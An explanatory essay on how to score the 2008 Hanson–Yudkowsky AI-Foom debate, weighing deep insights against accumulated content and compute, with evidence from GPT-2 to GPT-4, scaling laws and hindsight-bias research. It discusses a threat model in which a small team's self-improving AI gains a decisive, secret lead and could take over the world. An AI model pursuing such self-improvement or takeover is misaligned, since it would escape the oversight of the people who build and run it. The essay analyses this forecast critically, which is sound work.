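# What Counts as a Deep Insight When Scoring Past AI Progress

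## The dispute over insight, content and compute

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how machines would come to match human thinking and then pass it. Yudkowsky expected most of the progress to come from a few deep insights into the nature of intelligence, while Hanson expected it to come from a long accumulation of knowledge, small improvements and cheaper hardware. They held a live debate in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a 700-page book, consists mostly of the blog posts, comments and debate transcript. "Foom" is the debaters' word for a fast, local jump in ability by a single AI that improves itself.

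Enough has happened in AI since then for people to score the predictions. They disagree about who was right, often while looking at the same events, and much of the disagreement is about what to count as an insight. Someone who counts one big idea and treats the hundred fixes around it as routine gets a very different total from someone who counts the fixes.

### What each side predicted

Yudkowsky defines an insight as a chunk of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve (page 142 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book). The standard example was Newton's calculus, a piece of abstract knowledge that opened up a huge set of problems at once. A deep insight is one large enough to account for much of the progress by itself, though how large that has to be is part of the dispute. On page 359, Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is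 "unavoidable nitty-gritty". The answer given on page 406 is that intelligence is mostly architecture, meaning the general design of a mind, and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky used Judea Pearl's work on causality as the unit for one insight, considered what cognitive science did and didn't yet understand, and guessed that "about ten more insights" of that size remained. The number was definitely more than one, Yudkowsky said on page 445, and probably fewer than a hundred. Five pages later, Hanson objected that a foom would need many powerful architectural insights, and Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two". Yudkowsky was probably estimating two different things, first how many insights people still needed before they could build a mind, and then how many advances in design would let one machine outrun everybody else.

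Most of the case for small numbers came from biology. The human genome has about 30,000 genes for the whole body, so the plan of the brain can't be very long. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people but don't do science. Yudkowsky thought this looked like a small change in design with an enormous result. Hanson agreed that something had happened between chimps and humans but thought it was mainly culture, because language let people pass on and accumulate what they learned. Both accounts fit the one case they had, so it only weakly supports either number. Yudkowsky admitted that the estimate was among the "less easily quantified" parts of the argument.

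Hanson started with Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, decades ahead of almost everyone, but didn't come close to taking over anything. Hanson explained on page 10 that a tool needs both a few key insights and "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Replying to Yudkowsky's definition on page 144, Hanson suggested that insights follow something like a power law in how wide a range of problems they help with, with many small ones and a few large ones. A power law alone doesn't settle which group adds up to more, because that depends on how quickly insights become rarer as they get larger. Hanson argued on page 496 that, according to the innovation literature, most of the value is in the small ones.

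The other half of Hanson's view concerned content, defined on page 355 as the small, modular features of a system, as opposed to its architecture, which is its most important and least modular features. For Hanson, content included facts, such as the capital of France, but also anything in the design that helps a system direct its attention well. Hanson said on page 446 that what makes a brain powerful is "largely about content", and compared a brain to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, with the roads and pipes in the right places, but hardly anyone would move there, since a city is good because of all the people doing particular things in it. On page 341 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

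Hanson also tested the rival view with a calculation. If there were twenty deep insights and each made a system twice as effective, together they would make it 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

### Why the number mattered

Yudkowsky pictured the future as "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team acquires new deep insights, combines them with what others have published, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. This only works if the missing knowledge is something a small team can have while everyone else lacks it.

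An audience member at Jane Street connected the number of insights that matter to how far one team can get ahead (Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, pp. 485–486). Many small insights take time to accumulate, and Hanson added that they leak. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, so nobody gets very far ahead. If a single insight is all that matters, there may well be a period when only one team has it. Hanson had made a similar point in November 2008, in a list of factors that spread competitors apart. He wrote that a product's quality varies more the more it depends on a few crucial choices.

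The debaters largely agreed that fewer and larger insights would give whoever was first a bigger lead, but they disagreed about whether the insights were few and large. Even if they were, the lead might not follow. The same audience member pointed out that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast body of interlinked knowledge, and Yudkowsky had to rely on secrecy, citing the US National Security Agency as an organization that keeps its secrets.

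On page 351, Yudkowsky also distinguished whether compact insights exist from whether a group of a given size will find them in reasonable time. People who score the debate tend to overlook this distinction. If giant companies build AI, that counts against the scenario in which a small team builds it in a basement, but it doesn't show that the companies succeeded without deep insights.

### How a language model is trained

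Most of the evidence people now bring to the dispute comes from language models, which didn't exist in anything like their present form in 2008. A language model is a neural network, which does a great deal of simple arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a program gives the model a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

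Loss measures a model's error, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3, and at one in five the loss is about 1.6. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model hasn't seen, so that memorizing the training set doesn't help.

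A network's architecture specifies which calculations it contains and how they connect. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that can draw directly on earlier tokens when processing each token. Model size, N, is the number of trainable parameters, usually excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Data, D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the total amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the network runs on every example, compute is proportional to parameters times data, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes. The usual rule of thumb, given in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), is C ≈ 6ND.

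A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from these quantities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C can stand for model size, data or compute. L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls toward L∞. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above L∞ forms roughly a straight line, which a lab can extend to forecast the loss of a huge training run before paying for it. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes this promise as hard to keep in practice, though it also finds that with careful tuning the laws hold even for models of a few million parameters.

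The exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives early fits in which the loss falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by only about 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times more parameters. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. Hanson got the same factor from twenty doublings, but loss and "effectiveness" are different scales, so the match means little.

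A later version, the Chinchilla law, splits the loss into three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable, the second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training data. For a fixed compute budget, the formula gives the best split between a bigger model and more text. The paper that introduced the formula also introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times the data. Chinchilla performed better. The improvement came from knowing how to allocate the compute, so the case doesn't fit neatly under "ideas" or "hardware".

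### The 2023 scorecard

The most careful attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by 1a3orn, a writer on the forum LessWrong. To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the one book and looked for predictions on which the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence, mostly ones that the debaters had affirmed more than once. 1a3orn judged each prediction by asking whether the years since 2008 would have surprised someone who believed Hanson then more than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

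This is an informal version of Bayes' rule, by which evidence shifts the odds between two views according to how probable each view made that evidence. But neither debater attached probabilities to most of these claims, so the scorer has to supply them.

1a3orn found five predictions fairly easy to judge and gave two of them to Yudkowsky. The first was that Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand as millions of logical statements, was a dead end. Hanson had admired the project. The second was about whether AI would arrive before whole-brain emulation, the scanning and simulation of a human brain. AI is arriving first, while Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to. 1a3orn treats this second prediction as a small point because both men gave very wide ranges for their dates.

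The other three calls went to Hanson. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to have great trouble exchanging what they had learned, and improvements to one system to be of little use to another. Instead, the field converged on neural networks and largely on the transformer. People routinely reuse parts of one model in another, and an improvement to the transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. On compute, the last call, Yudkowsky had thought algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and roughly estimated that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson said that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods at a larger scale. He would have found the years from 2012 to 2020, when the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, much less strange than Yudkowsky would have.

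1a3orn put the question of few or many insights under "harder to call", not among the five, because the answer depends on how one reads Yudkowsky. It comes up in a discussion of whether simple designs generalize well. If Yudkowsky meant that progress would come from a handful of big discoveries, 1a3orn thinks the world looks "a great deal more like Hanson's view". If he meant that the finished design would be simple, he does better.

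1a3orn's evidence for the first reading is thin. It consists of an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, and 1a3orn's own impression of the field. Altman's remark covers only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and leaves open how much each improvement contributed, so two of the hundred could have produced most of the gain.

Content was also one of the harder questions to judge. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games, which seems to favor Yudkowsky, while GPT-4 was trained on a large share of everything people have written, which seems to favor Hanson. Overall, 1a3orn judged Hanson slightly ahead, but allowed that other weightings could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

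### Opposite verdicts from the same record

Yudkowsky disagrees. In an exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he claimed that he had come off better than Hanson when their debate is compared with what happened later. He goes further in a remark to another researcher, quoted by 1a3orn, saying that with GPT-3, "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". He meant that a simple system turned out to handle many domains, more than even he had argued it should. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars despite having no special brain area for it. 1a3orn searched the book for that argument and couldn't find it.

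Readers also disagreed, even about the easy calls, in the comments under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Two would have given Yudkowsky the item on exchanging learned content, and one of them argued that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse nothing. A third went back to the debate and felt that "Yudkowsky largely comes off better", despite his visible mistake in dismissing large, simple neural networks.

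Christiano himself gave a mixed verdict in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post that criticized Yudkowsky for implying a forecasting record that doesn't exist. Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good for having expected general methods to beat engineering for each separate task. But he saw no "unambiguous upper hand", because the debate was about whether a small group could take over the world, and by 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars.

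Another commenter, habryka, answered that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps sixty at GPT-3. Christiano said probably fewer than ten people had worked on each model, and pointed out that neither model came close to taking over the world. Ten months later, Zack M. Davis counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and habryka accepted that as evidence against small teams. By Yudkowsky's distinction on page 351, the list is much weaker evidence about whether the insights were few.

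Davis also made the best criticism of scoring by surprise, a year before 1a3orn used that method. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Davis first gave an example that counts against Hanson, who had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to read ordinary human writing. Large language models reversed that order. Davis then warned that this sort of exercise is too subjective to count as a forecasting record, because arguing afterward that one was less surprised than the other side is hardly more difficult than defending one's view in the first place. The warning applies less to the Cyc example, because Hanson named two events and predicted their order. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made a prediction about insights that was as easy to check. Yudkowsky gave a number and Hanson gave a rough distribution, but they never agreed on how to recognize an insight.

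## What counts as one insight

Yudkowsky published his definition in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a blog post of 24 November 2008. The post lists ways a steady process can produce a sudden jump, and insight comes third, after cascades and cycles.

A cascade is one thing leading to another. Farmers stay in one place, so they trade repeatedly with the same people, which leads to debts and then to written records of debts. Farming also fed cities, where someone could spend a whole life thinking about one subject. History sped up a great deal, though no single step was very large. Yudkowsky guessed that something similar happened between chimpanzees and humans. He attributed the human lead to "a whole bag of design improvements" rather than any single one. This complicates counting insights, because he also relied heavily on the gap between chimps and humans to argue that intelligence takes only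 a few.

A cycle is a process whose output becomes its input in the same way each time. One example is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and k is the average number of those neutrons that go on to split another atom. At a k of 0.9994, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Pulling a control rod out another foot made the difference, and nobody had to learn anything new to do it.

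An insight is knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems", meaning the problems it applies to. Insights can set off cascades, but Yudkowsky thought they don't cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

He also told a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover almost every sum they meet and evolving general addition would no longer give them an advantage. Someone who understands addition gets all these abilities from a single insight, but would do about as well as the creatures on the sums that actually come up. So a good score can't show whether it comes from one insight or many special cases.

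### A kind of thing, with no size attached

The definition excludes buying another thousand chips, which isn't knowledge, and the capital of France, which helps with hardly any other problem. But the range of problems can be any width and the saving can be any size, so nearly every useful trick in machine learning qualifies.

One such trick is RMSNorm, a formula for keeping the numbers inside a network to a reasonable scale. Developers have mostly adopted it in place of an older formula, LayerNorm, because it takes less calculation. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* (2025), puts it among the "smaller but sensible efficiency improvements". It works in practically any language model, so its range is enormous, but it saves only a little calculation in each one, whereas calculus has a huge range and a huge saving. Hanson's power law was about range only, and he added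 that wide insights give a permanent advantage and narrow ones are useful only while their problems still matter. By that standard RMSNorm might rank quite high, which surely neither of them intended.

Yudkowsky's examples are hard to count. He listed the insight of calculus as separate from gravity, mathematical physics as separate from calculus, and mathematics as separate from mathematical physics. Those could be three insights, or one very large insight that contains the other two. In the same post he wrote that discoveries are so unlike each other that "it's hard to come up with a common currency for them". He was explaining why economists seldom measure how many discoveries it takes to produce the next one, but the same problem applies equally to his later estimate that about ten insights remained.

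That estimate did have a rough unit, which was Judea Pearl's work. Yudkowsky named the book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and in 2008 he had given its subject, Bayes nets, as an archetype of a deep insight (Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, pp. 406–407 and 444–445). A Bayes net is a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. But a whole book is a large unit, and Pearl's contains the diagrams, a rule for reading off which facts are irrelevant to which, and a method for updating all the probabilities when new evidence arrives. Someone who counted those three separately, and split the other insights the same way, would turn ten insights into thirty without disagreeing with Yudkowsky about any facts.

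It's also unclear whether somebody has to understand an insight for it to count. Yudkowsky compared insights to the ribosome, the machinery in cells that builds proteins. The ribosome could make far more kinds of protein than it was making when it evolved, which made a vast number of later adaptations easier. But he called it only "something like insight", because for him a proper insight means understanding what is good about an idea apart from any particular use of it. A scorer who applied that definition strictly would exclude any change that researchers keep because it worked in tests, without knowing why, and that would rule out a good part of modern machine learning.

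The word "deep" also causes problems. On page 403 of the debate book, Yudkowsky's default scenario for a foom is an AI "built by researchers with shallow insights", which improves itself haphazardly. He associates deep insight with the scenario he wanted, in which the builders can guarantee that the AI's goals survive a billion rounds of self-modification. Three pages later he says that architecture is mostly about deep insights. The first passage seems to be about how well the builders understand what they have made, and the second about what makes a mind powerful. Someone who points out that today's developers barely understand their models could therefore count that as a success for Yudkowsky (he expected shallow insights) or a failure (he expected deep ones).

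### GPT-2 to GPT-4 in zero, two or hundreds of ideas

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Scorers cite this series more than any other, and they can describe it as almost any number of ideas.

It is easy to argue that the first step, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, took zero insights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) attributes the growing coherence of the series to the number of parameters alone, not to the architecture. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), presents its results as the effect of scaling up a language model. This count treats only a new architecture as an insight, so it excludes collecting the text and getting an enormous training run to work, however hard they were.

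Even so, zero is slightly too low. Raschka reread the GPT-3 paper and found that it describes the same architecture as GPT-2 with one exception. In GPT-2, every layer can draw on all the earlier tokens in its window. GPT-3 alternates such layers with layers that draw only on some of those tokens, mostly nearby ones, which reduces computation. Raschka, who has compared these architectures in great detail, was surprised to find this change, which the usual account of GPT-3 leaves out.

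Counting the named methods in the published documents gives two, the sparse attention just described and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second, people judge a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions it as the stage after ordinary training on text.

But someone else could count two insights with a different list. Before GPT-3, adapting a language model to a new task usually took a dataset of thousands or tens of thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often do the task from a few examples typed into its input, with no change to its parameters, and sometimes did it nearly as well as specially adapted models. Knowing that this works makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, so it fits the 2008 definition better than sparse attention does. Yet in the first count it was merely a result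 of making the model bigger.

The count of hundreds comes from Sam Altman. 1a3orn quoted him as describing a hundred little things, but the wording is slightly different in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Six days after GPT-4 launched, Fridman asked whether the leap to it involved technical advances or was mainly about alignment. Altman answered that OpenAI was good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together". He said it might look from outside as if they had done one thing, but it was "hundreds of complicated things" in data collection and cleaning, training, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the architecture. Altman was counting any separate change that helped as an idea.

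Improvements multiply, so a few large ones can produce the same gain as many small ones. A hundred changes that each make a system 5 percent better make it about 131 times better overall (1.05^100). Two changes that each make it 11.5 times better have almost the same result. Knowing how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3 therefore doesn't help us work out how many ideas the improvement took.

One reader of 1a3orn's post disagreed with the high count. The reader thought that the key insight of the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using a lot more compute. Training at that scale on more chips also took plenty of engineering, but the reader thought this hadn't substantially improved performance, and expected people to end up describing the difference as "0 to 2 concrete insights". More convincingly, the reader argued that the first system to reach some level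 of ability tends to be full of hacks, because of bugs or because nobody understands yet what is needed, and that people pare them down later. So the count of ideas in GPT-4 could fall over time even if nobody was wrong about how it was built.

This reply leaves out something that the 2008 definition includes. Knowing how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips lowers the cost of every large model, whether or not it improves performance for a given amount of compute. If that know-how counts, "compute plus engineering" already includes several insights, some perhaps large.

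Altman was in a better position to know than the reader, but he also had a product to sell and an interest in making it sound hard to copy. Outsiders can't check either of them, because OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, and anyone would need those details for a count. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for omitting them.

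OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 are easier to inspect, because the company released their code and parameters. Raschka compares them with GPT-2 and lists seven changes in architecture. They include RMSNorm and a new way to represent the order of the tokens. Another is a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. But the count of seven is debatable. One change just removes dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Another entry combines two changes, and Raschka thinks one hardly matters and the other is more notable. He also describes learned "attention sinks", which help with long texts, but doesn't include them in the seven. He guesses that most of the gains came from data and algorithm tweaks, which a list of architectural changes would mostly leave out.

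### Four claims under one heading

Replying to the same reader, 1a3orn admitted being confused about what the question was, suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky were too, and separated four claims that people had been scoring together.

Hanson clearly believed that improvements in AI would be incremental. 1a3orn was less sure that Yudkowsky denied this, and thought the claim too ambiguous to score without a definition of "incremental". Altman described small wins that added up to "big leaps", so the same progress looked incremental to the people doing the work and sudden to the public. An audience member at Jane Street raised the same difficulty, asking whether many improvements wouldn't quickly look like one or two if each made the next one easier (Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, p. 457). Hanson replied that the issue was how many people share in the improving, which is a separate claim.

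1a3orn favored Hanson on the separate claim that the improvements come from many people in many places, and the evidence for it is good. The parts Raschka lists come from papers published over several years, and the same parts appear in models from rival companies. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points to Google's PaLM 2 paper, which credits 18 authors for the data alone, more than for the architecture and fewer than for the computing infrastructure. None of this fits the picture of a few people working in a basement, but it is weak evidence about the size of the ideas, as is GPT-4's long list of contributors.

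Small insights don't necessarily spread between companies. Hanson expected many of them to leak, but Altman said that each of OpenAI's small wins was maybe "a pretty big secret in some sense". If so, one company can accumulate hundreds of them. But Raschka speculates that the leading models look so alike partly because employees keep moving between the labs, which would mean the ideas leak anyway.

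Yudkowsky does best on the claim that AI in its final form will have a simple, elegant design. In 2026, seven years after GPT-2, Raschka found that the leading models were still surprisingly similar to it in structure, with mostly minor refinements. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has written a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small GPT. According to *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), he describes the file in its opening note as the complete algorithm and adds that "Everything else is just efficiency."

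This is fair as a remark about design, but it would be a mistake to count insights this way, because Yudkowsky defined an insight by the cost it saves, so his definition is about efficiency. Altman repeated, with some approval, a remark that GPT-4 was the most complex software anyone had yet produced, though he also thought it would be trivial in a couple of decades. Altman was talking about everything that went into producing the model, and Karpathy about the algorithm at its center, so both can be right. 1a3orn gave this point to Yudkowsky but was unhappy with the word "elegant".

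The last claim is that researchers can tell a deep insight from a clever hack before they see the results. 1a3orn thought that Yudkowsky's writing leaned toward this claim and Hanson's against it, and that in practice people often don't know which is which. Altman, who didn't claim to know, expected that artificial general intelligence would take a big new idea, but said he could believe an oracle who told him that some very small ones had been enough.

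### Why few insights can still make a complicated machine

The simplicity of a design and the number of insights behind it are separate things, so a simple design doesn't prove that the insights were few. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* illustrates the distinction with rockets, which are very complicated even though steering one fundamentally takes only a few insights. An engineer can learn from the principles what has to happen, but still needs pumps, valves, and a nozzle that can stand the heat. A scorer who counted a rocket's parts would therefore badly overestimate the number of deep ideas in it.

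It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and count too few insights. Karpathy's program is short, but any program that trains a GPT needs a way to work out how each parameter should change, a way to use information from earlier tokens, and a rule for how far to move the parameters at each step. Different people found these over several decades. A program can be short because people searched for a long time and discarded what didn't work.

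1a3orn concluded that "few insights" in the debate was mostly about whether someone thinking in a basement could hit on an idea that, for example, doubles how well an AI thinks. For that question, it doesn't matter whether the resulting machine is simple. AlphaGo, which combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, was probably a more complex design than GPT-3, a single large transformer, but it didn't necessarily take more insights to invent.

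### Much content or many algorithms

Scorers tend to summarize the debate as Yudkowsky's one or two major insights against a large number of algorithms that people would have to discover one by one. Another reader objected that Hanson never made the second claim. At Jane Street he said that a mind needs "lots of good, powerful stuff in it", and he listed knowledge, routines and strategies (Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, p. 447). A system might learn all of that from data. Then people would have to find rather few insights, but the finished system would still contain an enormous amount of content, and Hanson would be right about what made it powerful. The reader thought this was roughly what had happened.

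The objection is reasonable, but Hanson wasn't consistent. At Jane Street he also said that there are millions of algorithms in a human head and that people are slowly putting more and more kinds of them into computers (p. 453), which sounds very much like discovering them one at a time. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a blog post he wrote after the event, he credited most of the big recent successes in AI to a better ability to combine many small contributions. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The other, Peter Norvig's argument that masses of data beat elegant theories, does fit the reader's interpretation.

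In 2008 Yudkowsky held that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, "not about knowing lots of ..." (p. 406). A language model does both. Its developers wrote a fairly compact learning procedure, which filled billions of parameters with facts and routines that no one entered individually. Someone who counts what people had to discover will lean toward Yudkowsky, while someone who counts what the trained model contains will lean toward Hanson.

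Hanson came close to making the difference between architecture and content a matter of definition. He told Yudkowsky that a head could hold much more powerful stuff than it does now, and that he would call most of it content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. He said that "if it's a million little pieces", then architecture is more or less content (p. 455). If a scorer accepts that, a long list of small improvements to the transformer counts as content because it is long, and no discovery of that kind could count against Hanson.

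## Why breakthroughs look small in hindsight

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not agree on what to count, and anyone who scores them now also knows which ideas worked. That knowledge affects how large an idea looks and how hard it seems to have been to find. An idea often looks smaller in hindsight because people have since found its precursors and learned to explain it in a few lines, but it can also look larger than it was.

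### Knowing how it turned out

Psychologists call the basic effect hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four outcomes. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The four outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff gave four other groups an extra sentence saying how the war ended. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so most of the students in them read a false one.

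Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34 percent chance on average, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the average was 21 percent among students who didn't know the result and 38 percent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and every time the students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

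Some of that rise could be reasonable, as Fischhoff admitted. A reader who learns of a Gurkha victory also learns something about fighting in mountains. Similarly, the success of large neural networks is evidence that they were a better idea than most people thought in 2008. The mistake is to believe one would have known this beforehand, and Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for that mistake. In one, 80 students learned an outcome and tried to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know. In the other, 94 students guessed how people ignorant of the outcome had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

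Scoring the debate by surprise, as 1a3orn did, takes a similar effort, because the scorer has to reconstruct what someone who had never heard of GPT-3 would have expected. One of 1a3orn's readers doubted that anybody in 2008 would have been surprised that more computing power improves a working algorithm, then wondered whether that doubt was hindsight bias.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. Something similar may explain why Yudkowsky remembered an argument about cars that 1a3orn couldn't find in the debate book, though Yudkowsky could also have made it somewhere else.

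The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians. The other failure, from 2024, also looked for a link with depression, but its summary is almost word for word the same as Seda's, so the two may not be independent. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment that is more relevant here because it concerned the results of scientific studies. They found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

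Hindsight bias may be weaker when researchers judge their own work. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 survey by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Registering a prediction in advance should have reduced any hindsight bias, but it was unrelated to how expected the results seemed afterward. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The test is rather indirect, but it would be wrong to assume that the bias affects every scorer equally.

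### Ancestors that appear afterward

Fischhoff's students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave a 5.8 to the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it a 4.1. So a reader's belief about the ending partly determines which earlier facts look important. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that warning signs are perfectly clear after a disaster but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

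A breakthrough can also look small because its parts already existed. AlexNet, the image classifier that people usually credit with starting the deep-learning boom in 2012, used convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over an image. It also used backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter should change, and a simple function called ReLU. Its builders invented none of these, so someone who traces each part to an earlier paper can conclude that AlexNet took no new insight.

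In 2011, the papers whose ideas AlexNet would combine were among many others, and nobody had marked the ones that would matter. AlexNet got 15.3 percent of the images wrong in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest to label photographs, and the runner-up's error was almost 11 points higher. The other entrants could read the same papers and had a strong incentive to win, but they built something else. That suggests the combination wasn't obvious, although some of them may have been held back more by a lack of skill in programming graphics chips than by not having the idea.

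A precursor is good evidence that a later idea was not a breakthrough if people who knew about the precursor were already using it for the same purpose. It is much weaker evidence if someone found it only by searching backward from the successful idea, because searching backward from a failed idea would also turn up precursors.

### Ideas that get simpler with use

One of 1a3orn's readers described how people remove the hacks from the first version of an idea. Someone who first learns the idea from the cleaned-up version never sees the false starts, and may think anybody could have written it down.

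People are bad at imagining what it is like not to know something. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognize half of them, but the listeners recognized 3 percent. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads while they tapped, and couldn't imagine hearing only the taps. A researcher who learned the transformer as a student is in a similar position when judging how hard it was to think of.

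An explanation that arrives later can also make a breakthrough look small. William Graham patented a new arrangement of the parts of a plow, which absorbed the shock when the blade hit a rock. At first nobody fully knew why it worked better. When the patent came to court, Graham's lawyers suggested that the shank, the bar holding the blade, could now flex along its whole length. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled against Graham, reasoning that anyone skilled in the field who knew that more flexing was useful would immediately have seen what to do. But knowing that flexing was useful may have been the hard part. In the same opinion, the Court warned against judging inventions by hindsight.

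### Ideas with more than one discoverer

Yudkowsky's standard example of an insight is Newton's calculus, which Gottfried Leibniz worked out independently about ten years later and published first. If Newton had died young, mathematicians would have got calculus only slightly later. Newton was dispensable in that sense, but calculus still made just as many problems easier to solve.

Scorers sometimes confuse how soon other labs would have found an idea with how much the idea improved AI. If three labs find it within a few months of one another, scorers may say it was "in the air" and count it as routine progress. The timing does show that no lab was essential and that the first would have had the idea to itself for only a few months. That is evidence against Yudkowsky's basement scenario, which needs a long lead, but it shows very little about how much the idea improved AI.

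Once everyone knows the answer, a rival's half-finished version can also look closer to it than it was. It seems only one step away, but at the time there may have been a dozen possible next steps and no particular reason to choose the right one.

### How patent law deals with the problem

Patent examiners and courts regularly face a question much like the one that divides the scorers. In the United States, an inventor can't patent anything that would already have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The law professor Mandel says that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". The judge Learned Hand called an older version of the requirement "fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague". So even with far more practice, lawyers have no better definition of a non-obvious invention than Hanson and Yudkowsky had of a deep insight.

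A very useful idea can be easy to find, and many patents cover ingenious inventions that hardly matter. The legal test for obviousness is about how hard an invention was to find, which bears on whether one team could have an idea that everyone else lacked. It doesn't measure how many kinds of problems the idea applies to or how much it reduces cost, which are the criteria in Yudkowsky's definition.

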